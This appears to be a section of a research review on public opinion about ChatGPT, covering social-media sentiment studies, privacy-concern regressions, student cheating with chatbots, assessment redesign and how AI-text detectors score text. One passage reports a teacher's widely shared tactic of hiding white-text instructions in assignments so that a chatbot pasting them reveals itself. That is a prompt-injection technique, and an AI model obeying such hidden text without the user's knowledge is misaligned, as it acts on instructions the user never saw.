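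Trust's lead over distrust is uncertain, because the posts that workers labelled show the reverse, with 44% distrust and 36% trust. GPT-5.1 recognised both categories well, so the difference probably comes more from how the team drew the sample, or from the posts it dropped because the workers disagreed. The 1% for mixed feelings is almost certainly too low, since GPT-5.1 found only 15% of the posts that the workers had marked as expressing both trust and distrust.

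The search terms strongly influenced which tweets were studied. For *ChatGPT in the public eye*, Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues (2024) collected 368,359 tweets from 13 February to 4 June 2023. Each tweet had to mention ChatGPT or GPT-4 together with a word from a list that included "bad", "wrong", "fake" and "dangerous", but also "great" and "impressed". A tweet such as "Using ChatGPT to plan my trip" would probably not have qualified. The team then removed duplicates and tweets with no reactions from other users, which left 178,416.

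ChatGPT sorted the tweets into five topics and a leftover group. "Concerns" made up 28.25% of the tweets and "Ethics" 13.59%, so the team describes 41.84% as apparently critical. A separate program classed 52% of the "Concerns" tweets and 42% of the "Ethics" tweets as negative, so about a fifth of all the tweets were both on a critical topic and negative in tone. That is a large share, but the researchers had built the collection around strong words.

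The highest share of negative comments was on YouTube. Mahmoud, Kumar and Spyropoulou (2025), in *Identifying the Public's Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 21,817 comments on 44 popular videos, mostly from established channels such as CNBC, the BBC and TED. Their software classed 70% of the comments as negative, 28% as positive and 2% as neutral. A second program, used to classify emotions, detected joy most often, at 28%, but anger, disgust, sadness and fear together made up 58%.

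The 2% figure for neutral comments is doubtful. Leiter and colleagues and Koonchanok and colleagues each found that about half of the early tweets they studied were neutral. The YouTube study used a program trained on film-review sentences labelled either positive or negative, so it was bound to label most neutral comments as one or the other. The study also removed comments of fewer than 50 characters as meaningless, which would discard opinions such as "This is amazing!" along with the spam.

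Even so, YouTube commenters may really have been more negative than Twitter users. They were responding to videos that included interviews with people such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, while tweets could be about anything the writer did with ChatGPT that day. With only 44 videos over 15 months, one popular video could strongly affect the sentiment of a month's comments. The negative share of comments rose from 42.9% in January 2023 to 73.4% in March, while Koonchanok and colleagues found that the negative share on Twitter fell over the same period.

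The topics people discuss also vary by platform. *Cross-platform social dynamics* compared discussions of ChatGPT on several of them. Education, including plagiarism and how schools should respond, drew the most attention on Facebook. Instagram users talked about making images, creative writing was a major topic on Reddit, and YouTube had the largest share of talk about money. A study of only one platform could therefore overstate or understate the public's interest in education.

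### The worries that compete for attention

Accuracy is the most common complaint in several of these studies. It is the leading reason for distrust on Reddit, and it was already prominent on Twitter in the first three months. In *Powerful tool or too powerful?*, Ng and Chow (2024) studied 4.2 million tweets from 1 December 2022 to 1 March 2023 and extracted the keywords most often associated with positive, neutral and negative tweets each week. According to Hedrih's (2024) summary of their results, *AI revolution or ethical dilemma?*, many of the negative keywords concerned credibility, such as "hallucinated", "simple mistakes" and "overconfidence". Others concerned political and religious bias, artwork taken without permission, fossil fuels and the outsourced workers who label training data.

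People can discover an error within minutes, for example when they ask for a reference and can't find the article. Cohen and colleagues identify invented citations as typical of their "Concerns" topic. Users can't see, however, whether an employee has read their conversation. Personal experience was by far the most common reason for both trust and distrust in Pessianzadeh and colleagues' data. In Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, Aria Pessianzadeh, the study's lead author, sums up people's questions as "Does it work? Is it accurate? Can I rely on it?" A concern that rarely produces a visible incident tends to get less attention in these discussions, however serious it is.

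Concerns about jobs come next, particularly on YouTube, where they are one of six themes that Mahmoud and colleagues found. One commenter, a 3D artist and teacher, had expected to have until 2030 to prepare for AI but now thought they had only until the following year. Others worried that a few companies would collect the income that workers lost. The remaining themes were AI's lack of real creativity or feeling, misinformation, the end of humanity, surveillance, and the hope of curing diseases and solving other large problems.

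None of the six is about cheating, which is surprising given how much people talked about education elsewhere. *ChatGPT in education: global reactions to AI innovations*, a different study from the one by Li and colleagues, analysed 16.8 million tweets from ChatGPT's first two months and found that education was the leading subject apart from general matters such as how to get access. Ng and Chow's lists, however, include "essays", "lesson plans" and "undergraduate paper" among the positive and neutral keywords.

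Privacy concerns on YouTube differ from those on r/ChatGPT. YouTube commenters write about spy agencies, Chinese phones and governments that use AI to identify dissidents, and one accuses Microsoft of broadcasting radio signals into the commenter's brain. People on r/ChatGPT mostly ask what OpenAI or another company does with the text they type. Counting the two groups together would give a larger but less informative number for "privacy concern", because a clearer settings page might reassure the Reddit users but would do nothing for the YouTube commenters.

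### Measuring the effect of an event

To see what makes security and privacy talk rise, Ali and colleagues listed 38 events between November 2022 and July 2024, including product launches, company deals, legal decisions and security incidents. They tested each with an interrupted time series regression, which asks whether a series of counts changes course at a known date. They used the seven weeks before and the seven weeks after each event, and fitted a formula of this kind to the daily number of posts:

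posts on day t = a + b × t + c × D + d × (t × D) + error

Here t is the number of days since the event (negative before it), and D is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The old trend has level a on the day of the event and changes by b each day. The sudden jump is c, and the change in slope afterwards is d. The error is the difference between the actual value and the formula's prediction. Ordinary least squares finds the values of a, b, c and d that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

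Suppose a forum has 20 privacy posts a day when a bug becomes public, and the number has been growing by 0.1 a day. The software estimates a jump of 15 posts and a change in slope of −0.4. Ten days later the formula predicts 20 + 1 + 15 − 4 = 32 posts. The old trend alone would have given 21, so the estimated effect on that day is 11 posts. It shrinks by 0.4 a day and disappears after about five weeks. (The coefficient c equals the jump only if the days count from the event, as they do here.)

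A large c could be luck, so the researchers also calculate how often chance alone would produce one at least as large. The usual limit is 5%, but with 38 events that would produce about two false discoveries for each concern even if no event had any effect. Ali and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the limit by the number of tests, lowering it to about 0.13%. They then read the posts around each event to see whether people were discussing it.

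These are the main events after which they found more posts:

| Event | Date | Subject of the additional posts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft invests $10 billion in OpenAI | January 2023 | Sharing data with other companies |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan | February 2023 | Personal data |
| OpenAI lets other companies build its GPT models into their products | March 2023 | Company secrets; security of the new apps |
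| A bug shows users the titles of other people's conversations | March 2023 | Personal data; security of ChatGPT |
| Italy temporarily bans ChatGPT | Late March 2023 | European data protection law |
| Samsung employees reportedly put confidential data into ChatGPT | April 2023 | Company secrets |
| Meta releases Llama 2, a model people can run themselves | July 2023 | Company secrets |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT Enterprise | August 2023 | Company secrets |
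| OpenAI lets users build and share custom chatbots | November 2023 | Security of apps |

Only two of the nine are leaks of private information. Most are business announcements, and some of the worry they caused came from a misunderstanding. Many users discussed Microsoft's investment as if the company had bought OpenAI and now controlled its data policies, and several expected advertising to follow. The paid plan led people to ask whether paying would keep their conversations out of training. A new product seems to prompt questions that users could have asked about the old one.

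More posts about a subject also don't always mean more worry, and all posts on a subject are counted the same way in the regression, whatever view they express. After the Llama 2 release, people wrote about company secrets because they saw that a firm could protect them by running the model on its own computers and sending nothing to OpenAI. Italy's ban drew posts from people who supported it and from people who thought European rules excessive.

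### What the regression can and cannot show about cause

The jumps in discussion begin at known dates and tend to occur in the subject one would expect, which suggests that these events caused them. A general change of mood would not explain why Italy's ban came with posts about European law, or the bug with posts about the security of ChatGPT. In the posts the researchers read, people also mention the events by name.

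The size of each effect is much less certain because the events are close together. Each test covers fourteen weeks, and with 38 events in about 87 weeks, an average window contains about six. Samsung's leak, for example, came a few weeks after OpenAI opened its models to other companies, and both preceded a rise in talk about company secrets. The formula has only one event variable, D, so it can't divide the additional posts between two causes in the same window and may count the same posts toward both.

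The forum's growth also complicates the results, because Ali and colleagues modelled the number of posts on each concern, not its share of all posts. If a new model draws many people to r/ChatGPT, posts about privacy will increase along with posts on other topics, even if nobody has become more worried. The trend b allows for steady growth but not for a sudden surge. Pessianzadeh and colleagues found such surges in their Reddit collection, which included r/ChatGPT, in March, July and November 2023, and link them to the releases of GPT-4 and Llama 2 and to OpenAI's developer conference. Four of the nine events in the table fall in those months, and a fifth, Italy's ban, came at the end of March. Repeating the analysis with shares would show how much of each rise remains after accounting for the forum's growth.

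Two further choices probably make the results look stronger than they are. The researchers found events by searching Google with keywords from the concerns they had already identified in the posts, which favours events likely to match. They also used ordinary least squares, which treats each day's error as unrelated to the previous day's, although a heated discussion usually lasts several days. This makes chance runs of busy days look significant too often, and Ali and colleagues don't mention correcting for it. The forum also averaged only 344 security and privacy posts a week, or about 49 a day. Only about five a day concerned legal compliance, so one lively thread could make a visible peak.

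A comparison series would help with most of these problems. Researchers could check whether posts about insecure code, a topic unrelated to Italy's ban, rose in the same weeks. They could also compare r/ChatGPT with a forum about a chatbot that the event didn't affect. If the comparison series rose too, that would point to a cause other than the event.

The method is also unsuited to slow change. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* found that privacy worries had grown as a share of the forum's discussion, but a gradual increase has no single date at which to look for a jump. In a fourteen-week window, it would become part of the trend b. Habits that build up over years, such as telling a chatbot about one's health, could affect privacy concern more than any of the 38 events and still not appear in the results.

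News can also change the tone of a discussion without changing the risks. Cohen and colleagues found that tweets on all their topics became more positive between 15 and 20 May 2023, and that average sentiment on "Concerns" and "Ethics" briefly turned from negative to positive. They suggest a link to the launch of Google's Bard, since many people were tweeting that ChatGPT was better. They base this on matching dates and reading tweets, which is weaker evidence than a regression.

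### Who posts and who stays silent

The 18,851 people who wrote about security or privacy on r/ChatGPT posted an average of 1.6 times each, so the total didn't come from a few prolific users. But they make up about one in 400 of the forum's 7.4 million members. Ali and colleagues note that people on this forum probably know more about chatbots than the general public. Because Reddit users go by pseudonyms, the researchers couldn't determine the posters' ages, locations or occupations.

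Cohen and colleagues used Twitter profiles to group the people who wrote the 50 tweets with the most reactions on each topic. Designers, artists and other creative workers were prominent under "Concerns", as were people who stated no profession. Academics and media commentators were prominent under "Ethics", where individual tweets also got more reactions. In late May 2023, the typical negative tweet under "Ethics" got 1.5 times as much engagement as one under "Concerns". Some worries are therefore more visible because the people who hold them have an audience.

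Studying popular posts is a sensible way to learn what spread, but it doesn't reliably show what most people thought. Ng and Chow, for example, found 23 peaks of activity in three months and read the 100 tweets with the most engagement from those peaks. The difference between prominent and ordinary users is sometimes modest. *Public Versus Academic Discourse on ChatGPT in Health Care* compared tweets by opinion leaders with other people's and found similar patterns overall. However, 20% of the opinion leaders' tweets were about the possibility that ChatGPT would replace health professionals, compared with 14% of the others'.

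Attitudes on Reddit also vary with occupation. In the posts that Pessianzadeh and colleagues studied, trust exceeded distrust among software developers, academics and business leaders. Distrust was more common among AI ethicists and the general public, and teachers and other knowledge workers were about evenly divided. Software inferred these identities from the posts, so the categories are rough, but the results suggest that a forum full of developers will sound more trusting than the general population.

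Concern itself may keep people silent. Someone who is careful about personal information is less likely than average to discuss it on a public website, and someone who avoids chatbots altogether has little reason to join a forum about them. The resigned users on r/ChatGPT believe that companies will take their data whatever they do, and people who feel this way may see no point in complaining. A fall in posts could mean that the problem has been solved or that people have given up.

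The share of posts about a concern can also be low because worried people mostly write about other things. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members who each write 40 posts a year, and half of them are seriously worried about privacy. If each worried member writes about it once, 500 of the 40,000 posts will be about privacy. That is 1.25%, almost exactly the share Ali and colleagues found on r/ChatGPT. The same share could also come from 50 people who write about privacy ten times each. Counting the different authors helps to tell these cases apart, but it doesn't show whether people who never mentioned privacy are worried about it.

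Even people who do post may give a simpler account of their views than they would in conversation. For *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 users of the Twitter alternatives Mastodon and Bluesky. Early in 2026, Bluesky's developers released Attie, an AI tool that helps people customise what they see, and it soon became the second most blocked account on the site. News reports said this was because Bluesky's users were against AI. The interviewees' opinions were more conditional, and depended on what the AI was for, how a site introduced it and what the technology involved. The interviews can't show how common such opinions are among the people who blocked Attie, but a program that sorts posts into "for" and "against" would miss these opinions.

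## Cheating with chatbots

Teachers and students know about cheating first-hand, but the early tweets on the subject drew more on the news than on the classroom. Li and colleagues, who sorted negative tweets about ChatGPT and education into nine categories, found that five of them attracted most of the discussion:

| Concern | Example from the tweets |
|---|---|
| Academic integrity | "Teachers are on alert for inevitable cheating after release of ChatGPT." |
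| Learning and skills | ChatGPT "robs students of motivation to write and think for themselves" |
| Limited abilities | ChatGPT "is like a lazy student who has wrong answers" |
| Policy and social issues | New York City bans ChatGPT in its schools |
| Jobs | ChatGPT "is going to kill a lot of middle class jobs" |

All four sample tweets on academic integrity read like headlines, and one reports a cheating scandal at a Florida high school. The category therefore mostly measures how far news about cheating spread. The timing of tweets on other topics also suggests that they followed the news. Talk of policy rose in early January 2023, when New York City blocked ChatGPT in its schools, and talk of jobs rose after the program passed business and law exams. The largest negative peak came on 28 March, when technology leaders published an open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments,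 which had little to do with schools. Over the four months, only 20% of the 247,484 tweets were negative, while 28% were positive.

Early reactions to ChatGPT on Reddit focused more on the dangers. Na, Staudt Willet and colleagues read 4,397 reactions in 25 education forums and found that most dealt with threats or classroom uses, and far fewer with the program's strengths and weaknesses.

### Teachers and students on Reddit

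Yüce and colleagues followed the argument for much longer. They collected 22.4 million posts and comments written between November 2022 and April 2026 in 26 education forums on Reddit, and kept those that contained "AI" or the name of a tool such as ChatGPT, Claude or Turnitin. A language model then removed 17,707 that were unrelated to generative AI, including law students' posts that used "LLM" to mean the degree. That left 253,222, or about 1.1% of the total.

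The team used LDA to find 18 topics, dropped one that made no sense, and grouped the others into five clusters:

| Cluster | Share | Main themes |
|---|---|---|
| Academic integrity | 37.1% | Enforcing rules on misconduct (12.1%); detection and false accusations (10.8%); personal stories of misconduct (7.8%); AI writing and evasion (6.4%) |
| Teaching | 28.0% | Classroom reactions (8.7%); help with everyday tasks (8.4%); redesigning assessment (5.5%); quality of learning (5.3%) |
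| Careers | 15.7% | Worries about one's own career (10.2%); choice of degree (4.5%) |
| Policy and debate | 13.2% | What AI can do and whether it is ethical (10.7%) |
| Specialised subjects | 6.0% | Choosing tools (4.3%) |

The cluster shares are more reliable than the theme shares. The two people who checked the topics often disagreed about individual themes, but their kappa rose to 0.53 on clusters. Many of their disagreements were over whether a post belonged under enforcement, detection or personal stories, which is understandable because one post can mention a professor who suspects an essay, the software that flagged it and the student who denies cheating.

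The 37.1% figure also depends on who posts. Two forums for teaching staff, r/Professors and r/Teachers, supplied 39% of the material. The leading theme in r/Professors was enforcement, while in r/nursing it was careers, at 32%. A collection with more nurses and fewer professors would make cheating look like a smaller worry.

To find out when the discussion changed, the team ran software that looks for dates at which the monthly mix of themes shifts. Three of the four versions they tried put the breaks in the same two places, which gives three phases:

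- **Detection, November 2022 to August 2023.** Detection and false accusations averaged 14.1% of the discussion. Their highest month, at 21.6%, was November 2022, which is odd because ChatGPT came out on the last day of it. Turnitin was checking essays for plagiarism long before then, so many of these posts are probably about ordinary copying.
- **Enforcement, September 2023 to June 2024.** The share of posts about enforcing the rules rose from 8.8% to 12.5%, as universities moved from spotting AI essays to deciding what to do about them.
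- **Practical use, July 2024 to April 2026.** Everyday uses, redesigned assessments and the choice of tools together gained 4.6 percentage points compared with the detection phase, and detection lost 4.4.

The team calls the last phase a "practical turn", but enforcement reached 15.1% in the last quarter of 2024, so people were still arguing about cheating alongside the practical discussion.

Negative themes drew the most comments. The researchers scored each post from −1 (certainly negative) to +1 (certainly positive), and the median was −0.29. Posts about enforcement had a median of −0.56 and 35.5 comments each, while posts about choosing tools had a median of +0.17 and 4.7 comments. Across the 17 themes, the rank correlation between tone and comments was −0.72, where −1 would mean that more negative themes always had more comments. Posts about the fear that AI will replace whole professions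 were an exception, as they were negative but got only eight comments each. Yüce and colleagues suggest that people respond more readily to a personal accusation than to a distant threat.

Differences between the forums probably explain part of the pattern. On r/Teachers, posts on any subject get more than 20 comments on average. On r/gradadmissions, where applicants discuss graduate schools, there is about one comment for every two posts. That forum supplied over a quarter of the posts in the positive theme about degrees, which drew few comments. Comparing negative and positive posts within the same forum would show how much of the effect is due to tone.

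Teachers and students mostly post in separate threads. A language model inferred each author's role from up to five of their posts, and by that estimate 17.4% of the 67,682 threads included at least one teacher and one student. Almost a third of these mixed threads were about detection or enforcement. Students started 68% of the mixed threads in which the first author's role could be inferred, and teachers wrote most of the replies between the two groups. Typically, a student describes an accusation and several teachers answer once each. Replies went in both directions in only 23% of the mixed threads.

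Mixed threads were also longer, with a median of six posts and comments, compared with three for threads with only teachers and two for threads with only students. The researchers associate the length with contact between the groups, but a thread with many participants is also more likely to include both teachers and students by chance.

The most popular post in the collection, with 22,888 upvotes, came from a teacher who recommends hiding instructions in white text in an assignment. A student who pastes the assignment into a chatbot also pastes the hidden instructions, and the resulting essay contains something that reveals the chatbot's use. But a student who reads the pasted text will notice the trick. The post's popularity suggests that teachers feel they have few other ways to prove their suspicions.

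### New text with no source

If a student copies two paragraphs from a website, software can find the page and a teacher can compare the passages. Students could always avoid this by paying somebody to write a new essay, but that cost money, took time and meant that another person knew. A chatbot writes the essay within a minute or so, often for free, and nobody else needs to know. Two students who type the same request get different essays, and neither matches anything on the web.

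Teachers have to rely on indirect signs of chatbot use, such as invented references, a sudden change of style, or results from AI-text detectors, which can be wrong. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), based on the procedures of all 140 British universities, describes growing reliance on signed declarations, students' admissions of AI use, and vivas, in which students answer questions about their work aloud. It also reports fewer safeguards for accused students than students' unions might expect.

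Chatbots have also blurred the line between help and cheating. Denise Pope, who studies school students at Stanford University, points out in an interview published by Stanford Graduate School of Education that teachers could never be sure whether a parent or tutor had helped with an assignment, and did not treat such help as cheating. Pupils in her focus groups wonder why a chatbot should be different if it doesn't write the whole paper. Estimates of how many students cheat therefore depend on what counts as cheating, and schools don't all define it the same way.

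### What students admit

*Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024), by Victor Lee and others at Stanford, compares anonymous surveys about cheating from three American high schools before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Cheating stayed fairly stable overall, though the changes differed between kinds of cheating, such as getting help from friends and using AI.

*What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?* (Spector, 2023) reports that for years 60–70% of students had reported cheating at least once in the previous month, and that the figure stayed about the same or fell slightly in 2023. Pope, who also surveyed students across 40 high schools, had expected a rise, and *High school cheating increase from ChatGPT?* (Piedmont Exedra, 2024) describes her as a little surprised. Lee thought that students found chatbots bland.

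Following the same schools is a strong design because differences between schools can't be mistaken for changes over time. But three schools is a very small sample, and the "after" period came too early to settle the question. In a Pew survey from autumn 2023, which Piedmont Exedra also cites, nearly a third of American teenagers had never heard of ChatGPT and another 44% had heard only a little about it. A tool so little known could hardly have changed how many pupils cheated.

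Britain has newer figures. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, has polled full-time undergraduates three times. Freeman (2024), in *Provide or punish?*, reported on the first 1,250, and Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, on 1,054 students who answered in December 2025. The polls asked which uses of generative AI students had ever made in preparing assessed work:

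| Use in assessed work | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report | Call it acceptable (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having a concept explained | 36% | 58% | 61% | 58% |
| Generating text, then editing it oneself | 13% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Generating text, then editing it with another tool | 5% | 18% | 17% | 22% |
| Putting AI text directly into the work | 3% | 8% | 12% | 15% |
| None of these or the other listed uses | 47% | 11% | 6% | – |

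Newspapers usually invert the bottom row and report that 94% of students use AI for assessed work. That figure doesn't measure cheating, because it includes students who only asked a chatbot to explain photosynthesis. The closest measure is the share who pasted AI text directly into their work, which has quadrupled in two years. The latest rise, from 8% to 12%, is larger than sampling error would normally produce. Some of these students may have had permission, since universities now set some assignments that require AI. Some of the 25% who edited the text first may have broken the rules.

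The share of students who think it acceptable to include AI text directly has also risen, from 6% in the previous year's poll to 15% now. Part of the increase in admissions could therefore come from students who no longer feel they have anything to hide.

These polls have no figures from before ChatGPT and don't cover copying or paid essays, so they can't show whether cheating as a whole has grown. One organisation ran the first poll and another ran the other two, so the jump between the first and second years is less certain than the later rise.

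Teachers' impressions of chatbot use can't replace asking students. Researchers at the University of Manchester and the University of the Basque Country found that many lecturers think their students use chatbots much more intensively than they do, according to pressetext's *Studenten nutzen KI nur selten zum Betrügen* ("Students rarely use AI to cheat"), a November 2026 news agency report. The comparison relies on students reporting their use honestly, but a lecturer who has just marked three suspicious essays is also likely to overestimate how much the rest of the class uses chatbots.

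### What universities catch

British universities recorded nearly 7,000 proven cases of cheating with AI in 2023–24, about three times as many as the year before, according to AcademicJobs, a recruitment website. The figure comes from freedom of information requests by *The Guardian*, which 131 universities answered at least in part. The newspaper put the rate at 5.1 cases per 1,000 students, up from 1.6. Proven cases of traditional plagiarism fell from 19 per 1,000 students in 2019–20 to 15.2 in 2023–24, which suggests that some students who would once have copied now use a chatbot.

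A rise in proven cases can also come from more checking, better record-keeping or stricter rules. More than a quarter of the universities that replied did not record AI misuse as a separate category in 2023–24, so the true number of proven cases was higher. Part of any later increase will come from universities that start counting. A fall in plagiarism cases does not prove that students have stopped copying, because a chatbot can reword a copied passage until matching software no longer detects it.

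In 2023–24 about 0.5% of students were proven to have cheated with AI, while 3% of undergraduates told the pollsters they had put AI text directly into their work. The poll asked whether students had ever done this, and not all of them broke a rule, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most students who cheat this way are not caught.

### What markers miss

A blind test directly measures how likely AI-written work is to go undetected. Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading published the best-known one, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, in 2024. They invented 33 students and entered them for unsupervised at-home online exams in five undergraduate psychology modules. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and markers who did not know about the experiment graded them alongside real students' answers.

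The markers failed to flag 94% of the AI-written work, which on average scored about half a grade classification higher than the real students' work. The AI scripts would have had a higher average than a random group of real scripts of the same size about 83% of the time. The real students did better only in the final-year module.

The Open University tested a wider range of assessments. Mellor reports in *AI can pass almost all level 3 assessments, study finds* that AI answers did particularly well at level 3, the standard of English A levels, and less well at university level. Training helped markers to recognise AI answers, but it also led them to wrongly accuse more students of using AI. Both tests used much weaker models than today's, so the final-year students' lead at Reading and the lower AI results at university level are poor guides to what a chatbot would achieve now.

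Neither test shows how many students cheat, because the researchers submitted the AI answers themselves. Self-reports cover only the cheating that students admit, recorded cases cover only what a university has noticed and proved, and blind tests measure how much AI work markers would miss. These figures cannot be reliably combined into a cheating rate. If markers catch 6% of AI scripts, and 5.1 students per 1,000 have a proven case, the implied rate is about 85 per 1,000, or 8.5%. That falls between the 3% who pasted in AI text that year and the 13% who edited it first, but the agreement is weak evidence. Reading's rate comes from one department's take-home exams, a student hands in many pieces of work in a year, and a marker's suspicion is not a proven case.

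### An old habit or a new problem

The Stanford surveys support the view that cheating with chatbots is an old habit. An article in the education magazine Kappan calls AI a change in methods for a long-standing practice, and argues that schools had a large cheating problem well before it arrived. The fall in plagiarism cases fits this view. The pressures students describe, such as too little time and too much riding on a grade, also fit it because they have nothing to do with software. If this view is right, banning chatbots would push students back to older methods, and schools would do better to address the reasons students cheat.

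Newer evidence suggests that chatbots may be increasing cheating. The share of British undergraduates who paste in AI text has grown every year since the first poll, and Stanford's stable totals for cheating date from a time when most teenagers hardly knew ChatGPT. A student who would never have dared to buy an essay may also drift into cheating by asking a chatbot first for an explanation, then for an outline and finally for a paragraph. AcademicJobs reports a study in which 38% of students admitted handing in work they couldn't fully explain, though not all of this is cheating.

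Honest students also lose more when cheating is this easy. One respondent to Stephenson and Armstrong's survey complained that classmates who used AI were "scoring higher for not even doing their own work". *Use of AI in university coursework making it almost impossible to assess* (Goodman, 2026) quotes a first-year English student who worries that what AI can produce will undermine her efforts.

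The evidence that chatbots have changed the nature of cheating is stronger than the evidence that they have greatly increased the number of cheats. Nobody has repeated the Stanford comparison with students who grew up with chatbots, so the total could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. But an unsupervised essay used to be fairly good evidence that a student could write one. It is now much weaker evidence, even when the student is honest, because the blind tests showed that markers can't tell whether a chatbot wrote it.

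### Redesigning assessment

Many universities moved exams online during the Covid-19 pandemic, often as papers that students completed at home within 24 hours, and some never moved them back. Chatbots then made it very easy to cheat in these exams. Phil Newton, a neuroscientist at Swansea University, asked every British university about remote exams in 2024. He found that 78% set them online but only 10% supervised students online, usually by camera and screen recording, according to *高校AI作弊泛滥成灾* ("AI cheating is rampant in universities") on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). In a report for the think tank Policy Exchange, Newton calls for an immediate end to unsupervised remote exams. He also wants supervision to be normal in every format, and employers to learn how graduates earned their degrees.

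England's university regulator took a similar position in November 2026. The Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026), a joint project with the higher education charity Advance HE, warns that undeclared AI use threatens confidence in academic standards. The regulator expects universities to make their assessments secure, which in many cases will mean testing students without AI, as Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) describes. The project's research consisted of roundtables, interviews and an online survey, so it records staff and student opinions and doesn't measure cheating. The widely repeated claim that coursework is now "close to impossible" to assess came from one survey respondent.

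Some critics of supervised exams accept that cheating is a problem. *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* (Rust, 2026) argues that universities can make assessment secure without scrapping coursework. Students can benefit from writing an essay as formative work, to learn and get feedback, even if it no longer counts towards the degree. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), a provost goes further and calls a return to pen and paper a poor test of students' skills. A three-hour exam can't show whether someone can research a question for a month, revise a bad first draft or use the tools an employer will expect.

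Stephenson and Armstrong recommend setting some assessments that exclude AI and others that require it. Each would have its own rules, so that students know what is allowed. Those that exclude AI would need supervision, because a ban on AI in a take-home essay mainly restrains the students who obey it. Dyson (2026) reports in *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* that England's exams regulator for schools will examine plans for written coursework much more closely when qualifications change.

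Others would change the task itself. Jonquil Lowe, who worked on the Open University's tests, advises institutions to focus on designing better questions instead of detecting AI. In *Trained to stop learning*, Dickinson and Marshall (2026) found that assessment design has more influence than a university's AI policy on whether students use chatbots to learn or just to produce something to hand in. A teacher could ask students to apply a theory to an argument from last week's seminar, or mark a sequence of drafts as well as the final essay. Stronger models make such tasks less secure, since a student can give a chatbot the seminar notes and ask for drafts too. The main value of these tasks is probably that they give students a reason to do the work themselves.

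Vivas are harder to fake, and they test whether students understand what they have handed in. But examining 200 students for 15 minutes each takes one examiner 50 hours, not counting second examiners or appeals, and shy students may do worse than their work deserves.

Even supervised exams are becoming less secure. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) discusses glasses with built-in AI and a case in New Zealand that an expert calls the tip of the iceberg. The expert warns that banning the glasses will not solve the problem. Invigilators can't simply collect glasses as they do phones, because many students need them to read the exam paper.

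## AI-text detectors and false accusations

Many universities use AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Human markers are bad at judging this. Students on Reddit often write about detectors with more alarm than about classmates who cheat.

*Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (DeVito, Vallala and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199 Reddit posts and 13,959 direct replies, collected over six months in 2024. The researchers searched for phrases such as "AI tutors in schools" and removed irrelevant posts by hand. GPT-4o then sorted the posts into 12 topics, judged the tone of each post and reply, and inferred whether the writer was a student, teacher, parent or someone else. Ethics and integrity was the largest topic, with 31% of posts and 51% of replies. GPT-4o rated 1,073 of the students' contributions to this topic negative and 569 positive.

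The researchers also read the posts themselves and found that about a quarter told one of four stories:

| Who is writing | Posts | Replies | Replies per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student who reports a false accusation | 108 | 4,893 | 45 |
| A student who cheated and got caught | 33 | 126 | 4 |
| A student who cheated, or saw others cheat, without consequences | 46 | 285 | 6 |
| A teacher who believes students cheated | 118 | 1,436 | 12 |

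Four of the five posts with the most upvotes came from the first group. Of the 108 posts, 28% named Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities already had, and 10% named GPTZero. DeVito and colleagues call these students innocent, but they had only the students' word for it. Students who cheated may also deny it on Reddit, and those who accept a fair accusation have little reason to post. The counts therefore measure fear of wrongful accusations, not how often they happen.

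Teachers worried about losing their jobs to AI, about pressure from their institutions to adopt it, and about students using it to avoid work. Some relied on detectors despite doubting them. Teachers and students were both more positive than negative about AI for personalised learning. On cheating, teachers feared that AI-written essays would go undetected, while students feared that their own writing would be flagged as AI. This probably explains why Yüce and colleagues found so much of the contact between the two groups in threads about detection and enforcement.

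### How a detector reaches its score

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The software feeds the model the text one token at a time and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. It then averages the logarithms:

entropy = −(1 ÷ N) × sum over all N tokens of log p(token | the tokens before it)

Perplexity is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities a language model gives each word in a text. Suppose the words in a four-word phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The phrase's perplexity is about 2.8, as if the model had been choosing among about three equally likely words each time. A less predictable phrase, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.02, has a perplexity of about 32. Chatbots tend to pick likely words, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote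 the text.

Predictable text can also be a sign of a conventional subject. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, measured the entropy of Czech texts, mostly from newspapers and magazines. Human texts averaged 3.30 and AI imitations 2.14. A cut-off halfway between them, at 2.72, would wrongly flag the typical thesis abstract from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, because those abstracts averaged 2.34. Newer methods compare how two different models score the same text, which helps to separate a predictable writer from a predictable subject.

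Most commercial detectors are trained classifiers. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes two of them. GPTZero is a neural network trained on large collections of human and AI text, and it classifies each document as AI, human or mixed. Pangram is trained on human texts paired with closely matching AI texts, so that it can't rely on differences in subject. It scores long documents in segments and combines the scores. Classifiers work best on writing similar to their training data. Al Ali and colleagues built a simple one that wrongly flagged as AI 1% of human texts similar to its training data and 80% of a set of old thesis abstracts.

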